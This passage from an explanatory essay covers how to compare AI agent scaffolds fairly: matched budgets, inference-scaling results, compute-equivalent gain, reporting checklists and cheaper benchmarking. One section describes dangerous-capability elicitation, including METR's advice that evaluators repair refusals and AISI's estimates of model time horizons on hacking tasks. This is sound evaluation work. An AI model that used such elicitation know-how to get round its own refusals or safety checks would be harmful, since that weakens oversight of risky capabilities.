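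| $4 | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| $8 | 52% | 57% | 61% |
| $16 | 52% | 57% | 70% |

The better prompt adds five points at every budget but, like the minimal agent, stops improving at $8. The scaffold does worse than the minimal agent at $1 and $2 because its reviews use up money that the first attempt needed. It is 8 points behind at $2, catches up at $4, and is 18 points ahead and still improving at $16, so a test at a single budget could favor either agent.

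The objection is right that a test at $2 misses what this scaffold is good at, but that doesn't justify comparing the scaffold at $16 with the minimal agent at $1. That comparison would show a gain of 30 points, 12 of which the minimal agent would also gain with a $16 budget. B in the earlier identity is the scaffold's budget, so P(B) is 52% here even if the minimal agent spends only half of the $16. If the researcher has tried the obvious ways to spend the rest, such as fresh attempts and longer reasoning, the other 18 points come from the scaffold's design.

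Real curves cross as well. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long run with ten independent runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models in a simple loop that summarised long histories and accepted repeated submissions. A task counted as solved if any submission in any run was correct. The table shows the average results at the largest budget tested, and the total budget at which ten runs overtook one:

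| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

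The models answered the first two sets of questions without tools, and short attempts were enough. On the other three, an attempt requires a lot of work before it can succeed. A test on Terminal-Bench with 2 million tokens would favour one long run, while a test with 10 million would favour ten short ones. Models also differ in ways the averages don't show. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten runs than with one even at the largest budget, although the test had only 12 problems.

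A larger token budget alone may help very little. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. In one version of the experiment, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct. Even then, 31% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. A scaffold that got the model out of this loop might help where a larger budget doesn't.

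### Estimating the most a model can do

A matched baseline is of little use to a researcher who wants to know the most dangerous thing a model can do. An attacker will use whatever works, so testing with a weak scaffold or a small budget understates the risk.

METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, recommends in its guidelines for such tests that evaluators use the best available scaffold and the highest-scoring version of the model. It also asks them to fix "spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, even when these first appear in the final test. The evaluator may repair the run by hand or count it as a success. Repairing only one scaffold's failures would make a comparison between two scaffolds unfair, but repairs make sense in a risk estimate because an attacker could make them too. Failures with no obvious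 fix still count if they appear in the final test. The evaluators must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR describes these rules as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

The token budget can greatly affect how capable a model appears. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. It also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. When the budget is small, models fail the longest tasks first. For example, with fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack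 that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

A single attempt with a large token budget can be inexpensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10 and the maximum below $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These gains also depended on the scaffold, which compressed the history so that the models could keep working. AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from that of the models.

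A more elaborate scaffold doesn't necessarily elicit better performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own general scaffolds and found no advantage for either product. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop, using Claude Opus 4.5. It compared Codex with Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one, using GPT-5. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

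Each model had the same token limit in both scaffolds, so the objection applies to this test. Because Claude Code's curve had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, the researcher repeated the test with 32 million. The estimated time horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks barely changed. AISI, however, found large gains from bigger token budgets on hacking tasks, so the right limit has to be found separately for each kind of task.

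Weak elicitation can still cause large errors. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. He also notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its main time horizon study and less on the others. METR treats its published results as lower bounds, but bounds that are tighter for some models than for others can distort the trend across models.

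How much effort to put into elicitation also depends on who might misuse the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adjusts the effort to the skills, expertise and computing power of different attackers. For an attacker with little money, performance at small budgets matters too. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

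### Compute-equivalent gain

An older approach measures improvements in a different currency. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much extra training would raise a score as much as a scaffold, a tool or some other improvement made after training. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score.
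2. Add the improvement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach that new score.

The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If the improved model does as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues include LATS among their examples, the tree-searching agent that Kapoor and colleagues later found to be far more expensive than simple retries. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, according to common estimates, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS could explore up to eight levels with five options each and called the model twice per option, or about 80 calls where an ordinary prompt needs one. Davidson and colleagues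 report the extra calls alongside the gain and do not subtract them from it.

Matching inference budgets tests whether the 80 calls could have been used better. Compute-equivalent gain measures how much training they replaced, so repetition alone can produce a very high figure. Another of their examples is AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, in which a small model with a million samples per problem beat a larger one with a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so the gain from extra sampling was more than 100. The small model took 1,000 times as many samples and had about 1/31 as many parameters, so it used roughly 33 times as much compute to answer, if the samples were equally long. The compute-equivalent gain helps in assessing whether a model trained with little compute could be made dangerous, while judging AlphaCode's design requires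 the comparison of inference compute.

The measure fails for many agents. A bare model can't browse the web or run code, and no amount of extra training would let it match an agent on tasks that require these, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs instead. They took all their figures from other people's papers, often with only two model sizes to compare, and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. When testing for dangerous capabilities, they recommend using the best available improvements and adding a safety buffer, because better improvements may appear after the test.

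### When success costs money

Matching what two systems actually spend raises a further problem, because spending can depend on how well they do. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested four versions of an agent based on Codex on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The general version has instructions to continue until the task is complete. The second has instructions to stop and report whenever it is unsure. No human reads the report, and a program reminds the agent of its goal and tells it to carry on. The third version adds a program that restarts lost games, and the fourth is built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. This table gives each version's average score in percent, with its cost in brackets, in millions of tokens weighted roughly by price:

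| Version | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.5, extra high | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | GPT-5.6 Sol, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 27.6 (9.4) | 50.5 (16.1) | 70.8 (16.3) | 89.6 (15.3) |
| Stops and reports | 34.9 (14.2) | 52.4 (20.2) | 77.3 (16.6) | 91.0 (18.0) |
| Automatic restarts | 45.9 (42.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 84.6 (18.4) | 93.3 (18.9) |
| Built for ARC-AGI-3 | 53.2 (64.1) | 71.1 (63.6) | 92.2 (27.0) | 97.9 (26.3) |

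In every column, a higher score comes with a higher cost. With GPT-5.5, increasing the reasoning effort sometimes raised the score more cheaply than improving the scaffold. The general agent scored 50.5% at extra high effort, more than the version with automatic restarts at high effort, for well under half the cost. But it never reached the specialised agent's 71.1% with that model, and Rodionov did not test it with an equally large budget.

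Rodionov points out that the better scores may partly explain the extra spending. A run ends when the agent wins or takes more than 1,500 actions on one level, and the count resets at each new level, so an agent that gets further can spend more.

Suppose a game has six levels, and an agent spends $1 on each level it solves and $3 on a level it fails. An agent that solves two levels and fails the third spends $5. One that solves five and fails the last spends $8, while one that solves all six spends only $6, so success can raise or lower the total. The second agent spent $3 more than the first, but the extra money can't explain its lead because it had already solved five levels after spending $5. If it had spent $2 on each solved level, it would have solved only two by that point, and the extra money might explain its whole lead. We can distinguish these cases by comparing the agents' progress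 at each amount spent, but not by comparing only their totals.

Rodionov's other results suggest that success isn't the only cause of the higher costs. He tested the first two versions on 106 labyrinths from AGI Maze, where solving a labyrinth ends the run, so success can't unlock further levels. Stopping to report still raised the cost by 7% to 30% and the score by 0.7 to 3.4 points. Spending more didn't always help. When the agents first practised on seven tutorial labyrinths, the total cost rose in every case, but both versions did worse with GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench, the change in instructions had small effects in both directions. Rodionov concludes that the experiments can't separate the effect of using information better from the effect of additional computation. He has published the run records, which other researchers could use to compare the versions at equal spending.

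### Paying to finish sooner

A more expensive system can be the right choice when time is short. Suppose an outage costs a company $1,000 an hour. One agent would find the fault in three hours for $6, while a team of agents searching different parts of the system would find it in one hour for $15. The team looks worse in a comparison at equal cost, but it saves the company $2,000 for an extra $9. A fair baseline for the team would have the same one-hour limit and could also use several agents, working independently.

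McFadyen and colleagues' ten short runs have the same advantage over one long run, because running them all at once would take roughly a tenth of the time.

The time people spend waiting for an agent also matters. Vats and Golev treat turns in which a coding agent takes no action as time taken from the developer. Paying for faster service can shorten the wait. Rodionov paid OpenAI for faster service for every version run on Terminal-Bench, where each task has a time limit, but didn't measure how much it helped.

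Time limits can also distort comparisons with people. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce machine-learning research. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr points out that human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent on this benchmark but had four times as long. He considers the difference in time reasonable for the models of early 2025, which stopped improving after a few hours. Newer models may need the full time for a fair comparison.

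### How much of the curve to measure

Whether equal compute is the right control depends on the question. In the invented example, someone asking whether the scaffold uses $16 better than the minimal agent should compare them at $16. Someone with $2 per task should compare them at $2 and choose the better prompt. A safety researcher needs the highest score any system reaches, 70%, and someone with a deadline should compare systems by hours instead of dollars. Readers can answer any of the first three questions from the full curve, so a researcher who publishes it doesn't have to guess which one they are asking.

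Most of a curve can come from one set of long runs. McFadyen and colleagues recorded the number of tokens at which each run first reached its best score, then counted how many runs had done so within each budget. METR did much the same for its scaffolds. At small budgets, such a curve may underestimate performance, because an agent that knew its budget was small might work differently. METR's agents receive messages about how many tokens they have left, so a few separate runs with small token limits would be a useful check.

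The high end is expensive, and a researcher has to stop somewhere. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast the score y is still rising at the largest budget, in points per tenfold increase:

g = [y(largest budget) − y(half of it)] / log₁₀ 2

They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1. In the example, the minimal agent's g is zero at $16, while the scaffold's is 9/0.301, or about 30. The scaffold's 70% is therefore a lower bound on what it could do. On Terminal-Bench, all six models still had a g above 1 at 10 million tokens.

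## What should a fair comparison do and report?

A fair comparison of scaffolds involves several choices that researchers have to make before they see a result. The order below puts those first.

### The procedure

1. State the question. A test of a design needs equal conditions, while a buyer needs to see each product as the company sells it.
2. Fix the model, its version and its reasoning settings, because a better model can raise the score by itself. Run both systems in the same few days, since Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers replace a model without changing its name.
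3. Name the matched resource in advance, so that nobody can later pick the one that makes the scaffold look best.
4. Run the strongest baselines the tasks allow, because a lead over a weak one may come from extra computation. The candidates are one call, several sampled calls, and a minimal agent run once or repeatedly. A baseline that supports a gain must use at least as much of the matched resource as the scaffold, and one that rules out a gain must use no more.
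5. Give both sides the same tools, verifier, number of graded submissions and tuning allowance, because an advantage in any of these can look like better design.
6. Test on held-out tasks, because tuning can fit a scaffold to the tasks it was tuned on.
7. Run both systems more than once, because identical runs give different scores.
8. Read the logs before trusting the scores. That is how Kapoor and colleagues found the leaked test examples in τ-bench's official agent, though only after they had paid for the runs.
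9. Report the difference on the same tasks with its confidence interval, which shows how much could be luck. Report the full cost too, including failed attempts, verifier calls and tuning, because readers need to know what the gain costs.

The report should also give the scaffold's exact version, because token use can change between releases. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, cite a study that ran 35 releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with one model. Token use rose from about 391,000 to 668,000 per task, with no gain in tasks solved. The report should give token counts as well as dollar cost, since the price of a model such as OpenAI's o3 can fall by 80% after release. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes publishing the full record of every run and the rule used to score the runs, so that other researchers can recompute the score.

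### Published standards

The checklist in *PACE* covers much of this procedure. Its seven items double as the fields of an evaluation card that authors attach to a paper:

| Field | What the authors report | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type of baseline, and what it matched | Minimum |
| 2 | Six resources for both systems, and how well each was controlled | Minimum |
| 3 | Tokens in every call, including repeated and cached text | Minimum, with details at Recommended |
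| 4 | Which side used more of the declared resource | Recommended |
| 5 | Difference from the best vote within the budget, with its interval | Minimum, with details at Recommended |
| 6 | Evidence, tools, verifiers, models, random seeds and task logs | Recommended |
| 7 | Computation spent on finding the design, including failed designs | Extended |

If authors didn't measure a value, they must leave its field on the card empty rather than estimate it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that critics could use an incomplete card as an excuse to dismiss a system.

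Requiring studies to account for the search for a design only at the most demanding level seems too lenient, given his own simulation of 20 designs with no real advantage. Ignoring the search led to falsely finding a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a nested procedure, which keeps the choice of design separate from the final test.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides shared software for running and logging agents. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The leaderboard plots accuracy against dollars and against tokens, and the choice between them can change which models are on the Pareto frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when measured by tokens, but for only one when measured by dollars.

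Even with carefully built software, a comparison can confuse the effect of the scaffold with the effect of the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the scaffold SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, while BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored within two points of SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the model changed as well. They keep the model fixed when they compare specialised scaffolds with general ones, and the specialised scaffold scored higher in 11 of 12 such comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, notes that the leaderboard ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

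Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, want to standardize everything around the model except each benchmark's tasks and tools. Their standard would fix how the scaffold builds prompts, stores memory and reads tool requests, and would require environments that reset to the same state. It is meant for comparing models, so a test of scaffolds would have to hold the model fixed instead, but it needs the same stable environments. When other researchers saved copies of the web pages behind BrowseComp, they found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible, so two scaffolds run months apart on the live web would be tested on different tasks.

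Zhu and colleagues respond to six objections, including that a standard scaffold would slow innovation. They reply that companies can keep improving their products, and that measuring the model inside a product is a separate activity, which requires a shared scaffold just as comparing racing engines requires the same chassis. The standard would also have numbered versions, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions.

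Another objection is that fixed environments are unrealistic. Zhu and colleagues accept this limitation and compare the test to a written exam, which can't cover everything in a job but treats all candidates alike. They add that someone who fails the exam is unlikely to do well in practice.

The reply on innovation is convincing, but the exam analogy is weaker because a fixed set-up can itself cause a low score, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

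Testing every model in every scaffold keeps the results from depending on one set-up. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) accepts either this full grid or a single fixed scaffold. According to Baltes and Treude, the paper tested three models in three scaffolds, and changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons.

Baltes and Treude's own proposal is better suited to questions about design. They want researchers to share one open-source scaffold, fixed at one version, and add features as separate extensions. Their planned experiment uses the scaffold Pi with five extensions, including subagents and a planning mode. Testing 16 of the 32 possible combinations is enough to estimate the effect of each extension and the interaction between each pair, if interactions among three or more are negligible.

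### What papers disclose now

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, audited papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for single answers. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described the benchmark version, scaffold, model settings, cost and types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment.

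The agent papers average 0.36 without the scaffold item, which applies only to agents, so that item doesn't explain the gap. One person did all the scoring, and some borderline scores could reasonably have been different. The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well later papers report scaffold comparisons.

Baltes and Treude's larger audit does cover such comparisons. They examined 325 experiments with coding agents, from 146 peer-reviewed papers published in 2025 and 2026:

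| What the paper reports | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Exact version of every scaffold | 15 (5%) |
| Dates of the runs | 5 (2%) |
| Records of every attempt | 31 (10%) |
| Input and output tokens separately | 28 (9%) |
| Enough to work out the money spent | 61 (19%) |
| Variation between repeated runs | 93 (29%) |

The experiments were designed better than they were reported. Of the 226 that compared scaffolds or their settings, 191 included at least one comparison that changed nothing else. But 115 included a comparison that also changed the model. Language models did most of the annotation, and the two annotating models disagreed on 8.5% of the answers. They read only the papers, so some of the missing details may be in the linked code.

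### A worked comparison

Suppose a scaffold for software repair solves 62% of tasks at $1.20 per task, and a minimal agent with the same model solves 55% at $0.30. The developers decided in advance to match the systems on dollars, and ran both three times on 400 held-out tasks. Suppose also that a rerun changes 13% of the outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, and that switching between the two systems changes 18%. Each difference then has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way.

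The scaffold leads a single run of the minimal agent by 7 percentage points, with an interval of 4 to 10. The developers can claim that it solves more tasks at four times the cost. For a buyer, each additional solved task costs about $13 (the extra $0.90 per task divided by 0.07). The developers can't yet attribute the gain to the scaffold's design, because the minimal agent had only a quarter of the budget.

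The fairer baseline is four minimal runs with a realistic selector, which uses only what a user would have. In this example, the selector runs the project's existing tests on the four patches, and a model then picks one of the patches that pass. The scaffold can use the same tests. Selection costs 4 cents, which brings the baseline to $1.24, slightly more than the scaffold. If the scaffold beats this baseline, the result supports a gain. If it doesn't, the baseline's extra spending may be the reason, so the developers also apply the selector to three of the four runs, for a total of $0.93.

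| Four runs ($1.24) | Three runs ($0.93) | What the developers can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 57% | The scaffold beats repeated runs by about 5 points (2 to 8). |
| 61% | 60% | There is no clear difference. A lead of more than 4 points over four runs is unlikely. |
| 66% | 64% | Four runs solve more tasks for 4 cents more. The design is unlikely to add more than 1 point at this budget. |
| 68% | 66% | The design adds nothing at this budget, since even the cheaper baseline beats it by 4 points (1 to 7). |

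Even in the first row, the $1.20 might be better spent on a single minimal run with a larger reasoning allowance, and another model might give a different result.

If the benchmark's hidden tests had picked the best of the four patches, the baseline might have scored 72%. That would be a pass@4 score, so a fair comparison would use the scaffold's own pass@4 score, not its 62%.

### Making the test cheaper

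This comparison would cost about $3,000 before any tuning. The scaffold's three runs cost $1,440 in total, the twelve minimal runs cost the same, and selection adds less than $100. Real benchmarks cost similar amounts. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold cost $715 to $935 in June 2026, depending on the model. Running two such systems three times each would cost more than $4,000. Comparing agents on a single task also takes many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that they would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to tell their agents apart on the flight-delay task with one model.

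One way to save money is to leave out tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which cut seven benchmarks by 44% to 70%. The rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of about 0.94, where 1 means the same order. Scores on the reduced set differ from scores on the full one, so a 7-point lead on these tasks doesn't mean a 7-point lead on the full benchmark. The method also needs published results for each task from at least five to ten earlier agents. It doesn't work for SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, because only four of its 65 tasks fall in the 30% to 70% range.

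A good overall ranking doesn't guarantee the right answer for two similar scaffolds. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find how much of a benchmark is needed to reach the same verdict on two systems as the whole benchmark. The partial run had to be wrong in at most 5% of cases, include each type of task in proportion, and leave at most a quarter of comparisons unresolved. These were the shares required to decide which system scored higher:

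| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | More than 95% |

Larger differences are easier to establish, and 35% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to decide whether one system led by more than 10 points. The cheapest quarter of τ-bench tasks cost only 11.5% of the full price, but they didn't represent all the subject areas properly, and running only those tasks missed four of the five leads larger than 5 points.

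Stopping individual attempts early saves less. Shi and colleagues train a program on earlier agents' runs to predict whether an attempt will succeed, and stop the attempt once the prediction is confident enough. This removed 13% to 26% of the steps on three benchmarks and shifted pass rates by one to two points on average. A shift of that size is acceptable when choosing among early versions of a scaffold, but many differences between finished scaffolds are no larger. The program may also stop attempts too soon when a scaffold is unusually good at recovering from mistakes.

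When the plan includes many repetitions, it makes sense to repeat only the tasks whose results are still uncertain. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested this approach on an evaluation with 200 items and ten repetitions of each. The approach removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine validation settings and led to the same overall conclusions. A plan with only three repetitions has much less to cut.

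*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that distinguishing systems that perform similarly may require almost the whole benchmark, and that early stopping requires a valid statistical rule. If a team checks for significance at the 5% level after each fifth of the tasks and stops at the first significant result, it will wrongly find a difference between two equally good systems about 14% of the time. The team should fix the number of tasks in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks.

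### A version for a small team

A small team could use one model and 200 held-out tasks, drawn at random from each project in proportion to its size. It would run the scaffold once and the minimal agent four times, with the same selector as before. At the prices in the worked example, this would cost about $500.

The interval is then about 6 points either way. The 7-point lead over a single minimal run would just be detectable, but a 5-point lead over four runs would not. Running 100 tasks twice would use the same budget and give a slightly wider interval, because reruns average out only the variation between runs, while new tasks also average out the variation from the choice of tasks. A small team should therefore add tasks before reruns, as long as more tasks are available.

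Some scaffolds already generate the answers needed for a baseline. A debate starts with independent answers, so the team can take a vote over them without making any more calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this vote when compute is limited. In his MMLU-Pro experiment, it would have used 78.4% fewer tokens than the full debate and scored 0.8 points lower, with an interval from 5.1 points lower to 3.4 points higher. As with the three-run baseline, a comparison with the vote can rule out a gain but can't establish one.

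Fixing the model, sharing the verifier and saving the logs require almost no extra resources, so even a small team should do all three. Ndzomga also recommends publishing a single file with one row for each agent and task, giving the outcome, model, scaffold and date. Another team could then run 200 new tasks in the same way and narrow the interval to about 4 points.
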